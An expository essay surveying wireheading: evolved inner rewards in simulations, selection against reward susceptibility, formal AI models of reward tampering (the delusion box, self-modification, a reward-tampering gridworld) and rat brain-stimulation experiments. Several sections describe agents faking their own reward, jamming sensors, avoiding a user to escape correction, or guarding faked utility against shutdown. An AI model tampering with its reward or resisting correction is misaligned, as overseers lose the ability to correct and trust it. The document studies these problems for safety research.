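The two groups also ate differently. An agent with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close, which took ten steps on average. Walking to the other box took fewer steps, so the agents that visited both boxes ate more. As with thirst, some reward functions took this too far. Their agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

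In a third experiment, a simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. The bird can't see the worm until it gets there, and after each meal a new worm appears in one of the other two corridors. The bird plans carefully from what it has learned, but it wrongly assumes that its current observation contains everything it needs to know, so it keeps expecting food where it has eaten before.

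| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps (average) |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best found: a little for eating, much more for actions it hasn't tried recently | 408.7 |

With a reward that matched fitness exactly, the bird usually got stuck and did far worse than a bird that moved at random.

The best inner reward differs from fitness because learners are limited. Their lives are short, they rarely get feedback about fitness, and in the worm experiment the learner also misunderstands its world. Singh and colleagues concede that a simple fitness-based reward would work given enough time, an unchanging environment and a sound learning method. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that a person who fully understood the world would do best by trying to have as many descendants as possible. Everyone else does better by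 valuing things such as food and sex for their own sake.

Tomasik argues on the website Reducing Suffering that the reward for each extra meal should shrink, because each meal adds less to fitness than the one before. An agent that never gets bored may exploit one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or dehydration, much like a rat pressing a lever.

None of the agents on these grids could alter its own reward, which the program calculated by a fixed rule. The experiments therefore show that selection can find a good proxy, but they don't test whether it can find one that resists tampering. The formula suggests that it would if chances to tamper were common enough during selection. In an invented example, a strong liking for sweetness leads a learner to eat 100 meals in an ordinary life but none in a life that includes a lever wired to its sense of sweetness. A weaker liking leads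 to 70 meals in either kind of life. If a fraction $q$ of lives include the lever, the strong liking averages $100(1-q)$ meals. The strong liking is therefore the better reward when $q$ is below 0.3, despite being vulnerable to the lever, and $q$ was zero for the ancestors of laboratory rats.

The outer search doesn't have to resemble evolution. Singh and colleagues used a nearly exhaustive search, which becomes impractical when there are many possible rewards. Barto (2010) instead calculated how a small change in the reward function would affect fitness, and adjusted the function in the direction that raised fitness. Starting from random reward functions, this method also found good ones for the hunger-and-thirst and boxes problems.

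### Evolved evaluation networks

An older model includes actual births and deaths. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992), each simulated creature has two small neural networks. The action network turns what the creature senses into a movement. The creature inherits this network's starting settings and changes them by learning. The evaluation network turns the same sensations into one number rating how good the creature's present situation is. The creature also inherits this network, which stays fixed during its life.

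Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world and spelled out the rules. The inner reward at time $t$ is the change in the creature's own evaluation:

$$r_t = E_t(x_t) - E_{t-1}(x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is what the creature senses and $E_t$ is the number its evaluation network produces. In their version of the learning rule, only the sign of the change in $E_t$ matters. A step towards a plant becomes more likely if it raises the evaluation and less likely if it lowers it. A creature whose network rates carnivores highly will therefore learn to approach them and will probably die young.

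In the rebuilt world, creatures die when their energy or health reaches zero, and they need enough energy to reproduce. The model is closer to nature than the optimal reward experiments because no program ranks the creatures and picks the parents. In those experiments, the program counted meals and used the count to choose the reward. A creature in the rebuilt world could fool its evaluation network, but it would still need to eat to survive and reproduce.

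Ackley and Littman's original account leaves out the learning rates and gives no statistical comparison between types of creature. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore ran 4,000 trials of each type and measured how long the population took to die out, up to a limit of 2,000 steps.

| Type of creature | Average survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
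| Fixed networks, no learning or evolution | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining evolution and learning worked best, as in the original, but evolution added only about 60 steps of survival to learning alone. Evolution by itself did slightly worse than wandering about. The 2,000-step limit probably explains some of this, because it leaves evolution little time. The design of the creature also mattered more than evolution. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of if-then rules, creatures that only learned survived for 1,149 steps.

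In much longer runs of more than three million steps, Ackley and Littman reported two effects that bear on wireheading. In the Baldwin effect, behaviour that creatures at first had to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually becomes innate. In the shielding effect, good innate behaviour then protects a bad evaluation network from selection. For example, if creatures flee carnivores by instinct, a network that rates carnivores as pleasant does little damage, so selection against it is weak. The faulty reward can remain in the population for a long time and become dangerous only when something changes, such as a new predator arriving that the instinct doesn't cover.

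So selection corrects an inner reward only to the extent that learning from that reward affects survival. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue for the related conclusion that an animal's inborn way of evaluating its actions must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

### Agents that learned to capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, deliberately built a two-level system. At DeepMind, Google's AI company, they trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each player takes 4,500 actions in a match, so the result gives little information about which actions helped.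 Agents whose only reward was the result didn't learn to play at all.

The game also awards points for events such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent, which sends the opponent back to base. Each agent had its own table of 13 numbers that converted these events into inner reward. Training then had two objectives:

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\Big] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{P}(\text{agent } p\text{'s team wins})$$

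In the inner objective, $\rho_{p,t}$ is the points event that agent $p$ experiences at time $t$, and $\mathbf{w}_p$ is the agent's table. The factor $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1 and makes later rewards count less. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the inner objective. To raise the outer objective, the program regularly compared pairs of agents by their records in training matches. When one agent was clearly weaker, it received a copy of the other's network, table and learning settings. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of being raised or lowered by a fifth, and the new agent played at least 1,000 games before it could change again.

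The reward tables changed as play improved, and no fixed table would have suited both early and late training. Early on, agents received a large reward for picking up the opposing flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for losing a flag roughly doubled. Agents began to defend their home base more often at about the same time.

The finished agents won more often than strong human players. Agents that used the game's standard points as their reward levelled off below the strong human level, but the difference can't be attributed to the evolved tables alone, because the full system also had a different kind of network and trained in a population. Two professional games testers practised for twelve hours against a pair of the agents and still won only a quarter of their games on new maps. On one fixed map, they learned the agents' usual routes and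 won consistently. The agents had trained only against each other, so the outer criterion could not penalise a weakness that no opponent in the population exploited.

The system differs from natural selection in two obvious ways. A copied agent keeps everything its predecessor learned, whereas a young rat starts with an untrained brain. And the program uses match records to decide which agents to copy, so the outer criterion is a number in a computer, like the breeder's notebook. The agents could not reach that number because they acted only through a simulated gamepad. Using winning as the outer criterion did not itself protect the match record.

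### How fast selection removes a susceptibility

How long would selection take to remove an inherited weakness for wireheading? Consider an asexual population, in which offspring copy their single parent. Some individuals are susceptible to a drug that mimics internal reward, and because of it they leave a fraction $s$ fewer offspring than resistant ones. If $p_t$ is the susceptible share after $t$ generations, the ratio of susceptible to resistant individuals shrinks by the same factor each time:

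$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1-s)^t$$

Suppose 10% of individuals are susceptible at first, a ratio of 1 susceptible individual to 9 others. To bring the share down to 0.1%, the ratio has to fall by a factor of about 111. If susceptible individuals have 20% fewer offspring, this takes about 21 generations, since $0.8^{21}$ is roughly 1/108. If they have 1% fewer, it takes about 470 generations.

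For a species that breeds at the age of twenty, those figures come to 420 and 9,400 years. In the five generations since chemists invented a century-old drug, the susceptible share would have fallen from 10% to 3.5% with the larger reduction in fitness, but only to 9.6% with the smaller one. A recessive gene in a sexual species would decline even more slowly, because individuals with one copy lose no fitness.

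The share also never reaches zero if mutation keeps producing new susceptible individuals. Let $u$ be the chance that a resistant parent has a susceptible offspring. Each generation selection removes about $sp$ from the susceptible share, and mutation adds about $u$. The two balance when

$$p = \frac{u}{s}$$

| Cost of susceptibility | After 5 generations | From 10% to 0.1% without mutation | Lasting share if $u$ is 1 in 10,000 |
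|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5% | 21 generations | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 470 generations | 1% |

In the bottom row, the lasting share is ten times the 0.1% target, so with this much mutation the population would never reach the target. Part (b) is therefore true only as a statement about frequencies. Even under ideal conditions, selection makes susceptibility rare but does not eliminate it, and susceptibility is rarest when it does the most harm.

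### The conditions for protection

The calculation assumes that every susceptible individual encounters the drug. If only one in twenty does, a 20% loss to those who encounter it becomes an average loss of 1%, and the decline takes 470 generations instead of 21. Tomasik's proviso that the drug has to be common enough is therefore a condition on the size of $s$. If nobody encounters the drug, $s$ is zero, and selection favours resistance only if it comes with some other useful trait, such as getting bored easily.

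For selection to produce steady improvement, offspring also have to inherit the differences that made their parents successful. Gwern uses this to explain why companies don't steadily improve as species do, even though companies vary and many fail. A successful company can't copy itself, and a new division or firm it sets up may have none of the qualities that made it successful, so selection has few inherited improvements to build on.

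Copying that is usually accurate may still not be accurate enough. In the formula above, if $u$ is larger than $s$, there is no balance, and susceptible individuals take over despite leaving fewer offspring. Gwern argues similarly that if human cells made copying errors at a rate as high as one in several million, reproductive success would be too weak a signal to remove the errors, and humans could not exist.

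Selection also needs enough separate lineages. In a population of a million animals, 0.1% is a thousand, but in a population of a thousand it is one, which may die by accident. In a population of 30, luck easily outweighs a disadvantage of 1%. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping their population of 30 agents diverse as a limitation of their method. Mutation could only scale their agents' rewards up or down by a fifth, so it could never turn a reward into a penalty. If all 30 agents had come to be rewarded for something that should be penalized, copying the winners would not have corrected it.

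Finally, the population has to survive the losses. Suppose that resistant individuals exactly replace themselves and susceptible ones don't. A million individuals of whom 900,000 are resistant will shrink to about 900,000, whether susceptibility reduces an individual's offspring by 20% or 1%. If only 1,000 of the million are resistant, the population will shrink to about 1,000 before the susceptibility is gone. Extra offspring can offset these losses. If everyone is susceptible and has 20% fewer offspring as a result, a population that could otherwise grow by a quarter each generation stays the same size. With 90% fewer offspring, it would need to be capable of growing tenfold each generation. A fish that lays thousands of eggs may manage that, but an elephant, which bears one calf every few years, cannot.

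## Theoretical arguments about agents that can reach their own reward

Natural selection makes susceptibility to wireheading rare only by acting on many individuals over many generations. Developers usually train one model at a time, so part (c) of the claim, that trained agents have no equivalent protection, depends on what a single agent does once it can reach its own reward. Some theorists argue that a capable enough agent will take control of its reward, while others have designed agents that, in theory, would not. Turner thinks the usual picture starts from a false assumption, because training an agent on reward need not make it want reward.

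### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave an idealised agent a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At every step the agent acts on the world and writes a short program for the box. The box runs that program on the observation the world returns, and the agent receives the output. The initial program leaves observations unchanged, and the agent has to discover that the box exists.

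The agents are versions of AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience so far, gives simpler worlds more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry this out in full, but the ideal shows what an agent would do if it reasoned without error. Ring and Orseau kept this method of reasoning and varied what the agent maximises.

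| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward, a number from 0 to 1 in each observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal once, as early as possible, judged by its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
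| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent has to weigh a box that may not exist. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Ring and Orseau make assumptions that count against the box. If there is no box, trying to use it earns nothing, while ignoring it earns a perfect 1. Using the box is then worth at least

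$$P \times 1 + (1-P)\times 0 = P$$

per step, and not using it is worth at most

$$P\,\bar{r} + (1-P)\times 1 = 1 - P(1-\bar{r}).$$

The agent will certainly use the box once the first value exceeds the second:

$$P > 1 - P(1-\bar{r}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

An agent that averages 0.5 by honest work switches by the time $P$ passes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. One that averages 0.9 may not switch until $P$ reaches about 0.91. The true switching point can be lower. For example, an agent that expects 0.5 from honest work whether or not there is a box switches once $P$ passes 0.5. As long as honest work earns less than the maximum, an agent that is confident enough in the box will switch. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored its world thoroughly enough to reach that confidence.

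The goal-seeking agent uses the box at a much lower $P$, because each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose its goal is to see a finished house, the box can produce the right images in 3 steps, and building takes 10 steps. Faking the house is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$ and building it is worth at most $2^{-10}$, so the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds 1/128.

A prediction-seeking agent can program the box to show the same thing forever, which makes its predictions perfect. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to do this, because it learns nothing about the world from a display it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Their recommendation addresses only self-deception, however, and an agent that wants to learn as much as possible has no particular reason to do useful work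 for people.

Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. The results also depend heavily on the definitions. Their reinforcement-learning agent is defined as maximising a number in its observations, and it has a device that can write that number, so it follows almost immediately that the agent will use the device. This does not establish whether training produces agents that fit the definition.

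### Adding mortality

So far, nothing in the agent's world can harm it, so it loses nothing by deceiving itself. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's own program inside the world, where other things can read and overwrite it. They also define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its program is identical to the original and 0 otherwise.

The survival agent has little reason to deceive itself. The box alters what the agent sees, but in this model the agent receives its own program by a separate route, so false pictures cannot restore an overwritten program. They would also hide approaching dangers. Ring and Orseau allow for an exception, a world where agents are attacked for leaving the box alone. The separate route matters because a real robot would have to check its program with an instrument, and if its score came from the instrument's reading, it could fake the reading.

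Survival agents have a different weakness. They may stop exploring. An agent might face two buttons, a harmless white one and a black one that appears to wipe the agent's program for a step before restoring it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it will never press the black button again. It then won't find out if the button has become harmless, or if it now opens a shelter that would protect the agent for centuries. A species is less likely to get stuck like this, because its members press different buttons and the death of one leaves the others alive.

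Mortality also changes the reinforcement-learning agent. Ring and Orseau consider a special case with three conditions:

- The agent's program can be only the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zeros.
- The box can raise the reward to 1 and still pass on everything else the world sends, including the reward the agent would honestly have received.
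- The agent already knows how its world works and plans perfectly.

An intact agent in this position always sets its reward to 1. If something turns it into the simpleton, its reward is 0 from then on. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 exactly when its program is intact, which is also when the survival agent scores 1. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so they behave identically. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn about its world to end up behaving in much the same way.

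An agent can chase reward without neglecting its survival, so survival doesn't show that an agent can't be fooled. The rat at the lever starves because it plans poorly. An ideal wireheader would eat, lock the door and guard the power supply so that it could keep pressing. A test that keeps whichever agents are still running would keep this one, which matters for proposals to use survival as a design goal. Natural selection also depends on descendants, and the wireheader has no reason to produce any unless they would help guard the lever. Part (b) of the claim can therefore hold against a perfect wireheader, but only because natural selection requires reproduction.

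The equivalence also depends on the range of the rewards, because a wireheading agent protects its life only if death gives it less than the reward it fakes. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats death as a state where the reward is 0 forever. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an agent that knows its environment tries to stay alive, because ten more steps at an average reward of 0.6 total 6, while death totals 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward but leaves death at 0, the same ten steps total −4 and the agent seeks death, even though shifting every reward by a constant normally doesn't change what an agent does. With a delusion box, this second agent could give itself the maximum reward of 0 at every step. Death gives the same reward, so the agent would have no preference between them.

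### Goals defined over a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) found the knowledge-seeking agent too specialised to be a general answer and looked for one in ordinary human motives. Hibbard gives the example of wanting his dogs to be happy while they are out of sight, probably in the kitchen. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy this wish, because the wish is about the dogs in his mental picture of the world, not the ones on screen.

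In this design, the agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations. It then calculates utility, its score for how good things are, from the state of the model. In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a variable works like an on/off switch that holds its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent guesses the next position and scores 1 if the guess is right. It can also replace what it sees of the switch with anything it chooses.

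While the agent watches the real switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the override on, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves the override off. An agent that scored its guesses against the display would turn the override on, because it could then set the display itself and be right every time.

The agent needs some way to tell the switch from the display. During training, it overrides the display for a step or two and then stops. The display shows the old position again, so something behind it must have stored that position. The designer has described the target in advance as "the environment variable that is observed", and this description refers to the stored position.

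Hibbard acknowledges that the method works only if the designer's description matches something in the model that the agent eventually learns. For example, a utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy" needs a model that contains both John Smith and health. The world must also remain partly unpredictable, because an agent that had learned a fully predictable world would lose nothing by no longer observing it. Hibbard also acknowledges that two examples don't prove that a broad class of agents will behave this way. A short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), adds that the model has to be accurate, though an agent with a bad model has more urgent problems and may not survive long enough to wirehead.

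A further difficulty is that sensors are part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a goal such as "my reward sensor reads 1" is also a goal about the state of the world, and an agent with that goal will jam the sensor to achieve it. Defining utility over a world model therefore helps only if the utility does not depend on the condition of the agent's own sensors.

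### Treating reward as evidence

Writing down a utility function for a vague aim such as making people happy is hard, while giving a reward is easy. Everitt and Hutter try to keep that convenience. Their agent assumes that some true utility function exists and uses the reward as evidence of what it is. It values an action $a$ at

$$\text{value of } a=\sum_{s} p(s\mid a)\,\sum_{r} p(r\mid s)\,\sum_{u} q(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

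- $p(s\mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$.
- $p(r\mid s)$ is the probability of then observing reward $r$.
- $q(u\mid s,r)$ is the agent's belief, after observing $r$ in $s$, that $u$ is the true utility function. Before it observes anything, this belief is $q(u)$.
- $u(s)$ is what the state is worth if that belief is correct.

This doesn't prevent wireheading by itself. A reward of $r$ in state $s$ rules out every utility function that gives $s$ any other value, so averaging $u(s)$ over the remaining functions always gives $r$. An agent that maximises this average therefore still maximises reward.

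Everitt and Hutter illustrate this failure with chess. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to the theory that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the theory that losing is worth +1. It can reach a neutral position, worth 0 on either theory, or it can lose on purpose and jam its sensor so that it reads 1. If it loses and jams the sensor, it will become certain that losing was worth +1 all along. It therefore values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0, so it chooses to lose.

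The remedy is to allow only actions for which two predictions agree. One is the agent's prediction of the reward it will observe. The other is the reward it should expect given what it currently believes about the true utility function. An agent that plans to jam its sensor is certain that it will observe 1, but its beliefs about losing give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. Among permitted actions, the formula becomes simpler:

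$$\text{value of } a=\sum_{s} p(s\mid a)\,\sum_{u} q(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer enters the calculation. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from what it observes. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's belief that there is milk inside, but seeing milk should.

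They also tried the rule in a toy world with twenty states, some with an accurate sensor and some with a corrupted one. An ordinary reinforcement learner always went to a state where the sensor gave its maximum reading. Under most settings, the rule left the new agent with only accurate-sensor states to choose from.

The proof requires the two sets of predictions to agree whenever the sensor is uncorrupted, and no one yet knows how to build an agent that reliably meets this condition. It covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that sensors are corrupted only when the agent deliberately corrupts them. The rule removes only the agent's motive for tampering, so an accident or someone else could still corrupt the sensor.

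### Judging a change before or after making it

Tomasik suggests that whether an agent wireheads may depend entirely on whether it judges plans by its present goals or its future reward. An agent that could rewrite its own code to always report the maximum reward would do so if it judged the plan by the reward it would report afterwards, but would decline if it judged the plan by its present goals, because it would stop pursuing them.

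Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give a formal version of this distinction:

$$\text{after: } \mathbb{E}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k) \qquad\qquad \text{before: } \mathbb{E}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to time $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later events count for less. The two sums differ only in the utility function. In the first, the agent scores each future moment by the function it will have by then, $u_{k+1}$. In the second, it uses the one it has now, $u_t$.

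A chess program that wins 60% of its games might find a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. If it judges the change by the utility function it would have afterward, every game is worth 1, and it runs the command. Its current utility function counts only wins, so if the program would win just 5% of its games after the change, the expected value of each game falls from 0.6 to 0.05 and it does not run the command.

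Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that an agent of the "before" kind makes only harmless changes to itself if it foresees how each change will alter its later behaviour. An agent that uses its present goals but lacks this foresight is indifferent to changing itself and may wreck itself by accident. They say the main danger with an agent of the "after" kind is that it becomes a survival agent, which protects its faked utility and is hard to stop.

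An agent with the safer design protects its present goals, even from designers who want to correct a mistake in them. It may switch off its own ability to learn new goals, or stop exploring, since learning new goals and exploring can both reduce how well it achieves its current ones.

More importantly for wireheading, the theorem covers changes to the agent's goals but not to its senses. If the chess program's present goal is to receive a high reward, it can keep that goal and tamper with the reward signal. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner does this, using the delusion box to get a high reward without changing its goal. Judging plans by present goals protects the reward signal only if those goals concern something else, such as winning at chess.

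*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid world to show how much depends on details. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. Passing the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also step on tiles that change what the function rewards.

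| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will observe | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, and collects both |
| Uses the current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the current reward function and ignores the effect of future corrections | Leaves the tiles alone, lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |

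Only the last agent does what its designers wanted, and it does so because it plans as though nobody will ever correct it. This result holds only if changing the reward function has no other effect on the world. Otherwise an agent might change it for another reason, such as to convince others that it will cooperate. The function must also score only the state of the world, not its own settings.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

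In all of these designs, the designer specifies what the agent maximises. Turner's argument is about networks that start with no goals and are adjusted after each reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would wirehead, because it is defined to maximise reward, but doubts that training produces anything like AIXI.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that the robot's network had just carried out, which probably had to do with rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns what the button does and could press it itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because nothing in its history has strengthened decisions made for the sake of the button. A robot that cares about rubbish can also predict that pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing, and that it would then collect less rubbish. This is again the "before" kind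 of judgement, but here it comes from training rather than design.

Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning methods converge on the behaviour with the highest reward, but the proofs require the learner to try every action in every situation, including the fatal ones, and real learners don't do this. Turner answers objections based on these proofs with the example of a drug that would be extremely rewarding but is available only on the other side of the world. A learner that met the conditions of the proofs would end up travelling there to take it. Ring and Orseau's assumption that the agent has explored enough to believe in the box is open to the same doubt, because an agent can believe in a box it has never used, and the belief alone doesn't train it to want what the box supplies.

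Turner also disputes the reply that training must produce agents that seek reward because it selects for reward. The counterexample is again evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced animals that want food, sex and company. Selection also can't separate reward from whatever always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red things just as strongly as seeking reward.

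The parallel with evolution shows that being selected for reward doesn't imply seeking it, but it doesn't show how often training produces reward-seekers. The parallel is also weaker because reward is a signal, and language models have already read about it. Fitness produces no signal that an animal could learn to recognise, and no animal could have wanted genetic fitness before anyone had the concept. Turner's later essay made a concession about what language models have read. Pope thinks the better comparison is with an animal's internal reward, and Turner makes a concession here too. Turner thinks most people who weren't very hungry would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

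### Replies from exploration, planning and inner learners

In the discussion of Turner's essay, one participant relied mainly on incomplete exploration. An agent that has come to value its task can avoid situations in which the reward no longer matches the task, much as a person can decide never to try cocaine. A critic replied that this works only if reward and task have matched almost perfectly up to that point. If human raters wrongly mark down 2% of correct answers, a model that aims for the rater's approval will consistently score slightly higher than one that aims for the truth, so every round of training will slightly favour it. The participant answered that other features of training, such as penalties that keep a network simple, could favour the truth-seeking model by more than that.

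Planning raises a different difficulty for Turner's argument, which mainly concerns methods like REINFORCE that strengthen or weaken behaviour directly. Other systems predict the results of their options and pick the best. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, examines possible continuations and favours moves that seem likely to win. Developers can also have a language model write twenty answers, score them with a second model, and return the highest-scoring one. This maximises the score regardless of what goals, if any, the first model has. One participant, who had researched dopamine, expects planners to pursue reward more closely as they become more capable.

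A system can maximise a score without being inclined to tamper with it. AlphaZero, for example, searches only over legal moves, none of which changes how the result is recorded. For planners with a wider choice of actions, Tomasik argues that the inclination to tamper depends on how they score their predictions. A planner that scores them by the reward it expects to observe will value tampering, while one that scores them by what it already cares about may not. We can't tell which of these an agent does just from knowing that it plans.

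Gwern objects that a simple learning algorithm can produce a network that plans. Suppose there are two slot machines, and only the left one pays. REINFORCE trains a network with no memory to choose the left machine. If the machines swap after training stops, the network keeps choosing left forever. Gwern agrees that this network doesn't pursue reward. Suppose instead that the network has a memory and can see its recent winnings, and that the machines swap many times during training. After training, its parameters no longer change, yet when the machines swap, it loses perhaps five times and then moves to the other one. REINFORCE contains no model of the machines, but it has produced a network that tracks which one is paying and chooses it.

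This also reverses the evolutionary parallel, because evolution has no foresight but produced people who think several moves ahead to win a game of Go. A method that doesn't itself plan for reward can therefore produce something that does. Gwern adds that the reverse also happens, since a planner's conclusions can be reduced to a rule that takes little computation, such as "switch after several losses".

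The example refutes any general claim that methods like REINFORCE can't produce reward-seekers, but it doesn't show that the network would wirehead. With only two machines, "find the machine that pays" and "make the winnings display go up" lead to the same choice. If a third lever that writes false winnings to the display is there during training, the network will very probably learn to pull it. If the lever first appears after training, and the network can tell what it does, the two aims lead to different choices, and we can't tell from Gwern's argument which one the network learned.

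An agent might also seek reward without caring about it. Suppose an agent has come to like raspberries, and its trainer starts to reward blueberries more. If each reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, picking blueberries will give the agent a taste for them, so an agent that wants to keep its present tastes should refuse to pick them. If the trainer instead compares whole agents and keeps those with the highest total reward, the agent should pick as many blueberries as it can, because a high total lets it survive with its liking for raspberries intact. One participant suggested that continuous learning within a life is more like the first case, and that training with an update at the end of each episode is more like the second. If so, the closer a training method is to natural selection, the more reason a far-sighted agent has to seek a high score, whatever it wants.

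### Which disputes are empirical

Two of the points here are matters of logic, so no experiment could overturn them. The first is that an agent that by definition maximises a number it observes, and can easily set that number itself, will do so. The second, which doesn't conflict with the first, is that an agent selected for reward doesn't necessarily seek reward.

The disagreement is about which kind of agent a given training method produces, which is an empirical question. The answer depends on how often agents get a chance to tamper while they are still learning, whether small errors in the reward are enough to teach a model to aim for the rater's approval, and what a trained planner does when pursuing reward first conflicts with doing the task. Researchers have begun to run experiments on these questions, including Africa and Ting, who used language models that grade themselves. In *Satisfied,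 Not Solving* (2026), small agents solved a grid-world task in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when they also had an action that tampered with their reward. Turner could accept that result. In the 2022 essay, Turner grants that an agent that finds the reward button early in training may learn to press it, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do.

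## Animals and people who stimulate their own reward systems

An animal normally can't stimulate its reward circuitry directly, because the circuitry is inside its skull. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, two researchers in Montreal, accidentally gave a rat a way to do it. As Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, they meant to stimulate a structure in the midbrain, but Olds was new to the surgery and the first electrode ended up in the forebrain. Olds let the rat loose on a table top and switched on the current whenever it wandered into a particular corner. The rat kept going back to that corner, and when Olds began rewarding it for going to a different part of the table, it went there instead.

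Part (b) of the claim, that natural selection removes organisms that tamper with their internal reward, doesn't apply to electrodes, because selection has never acted on this kind of tampering. But the experiments that followed show how well an evolved brain resists it.

### Rats at the lever

Milner built a box with a lever that sent a brief current to an electrode in the rat's brain at each press. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* says that a rat spent three hours in the box with the current connected and half an hour with it disconnected, while the experimenters noted whether the rat pressed the lever at least once in each 30-second interval. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, pressed 75 to 92% of the time with the current on and 6 to 21% of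 the time with it off.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes two experiments suggesting that rats sought out the current, rather than it merely setting off a compulsion in a small, bare box. In one, rats ran a maze to reach a pedal that delivered the current. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day but 12 seconds on the fourth, although they had felt no current since the day before. They had learned where to get it. In the other, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to earn three more stimulations at a second lever. Olds raised the shock until the rat stopped crossing. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours tolerated for food.

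The effect depended heavily on where the electrode was. Of 76 electrodes placed roughly at random, 36 were rewarding, 11 were punishing, and the rest were neither. At the best sites, rats pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) points out that no rats died in the original experiments, although the popular version of the story has them starving to death at the lever. It adds that a dolphin said to have died of pleasure more likely died of a seizure, after an experimenter hammered its electrode in. Later experiments did find rats that neglected food. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, kept 16 rats without water for all but half an hour a day, when they could press one lever for water or another for brain stimulation.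 Over four days, eight of them almost completely ignored the water. When Rossi and Stutz repeated the test with food, the same eight ignored the food.

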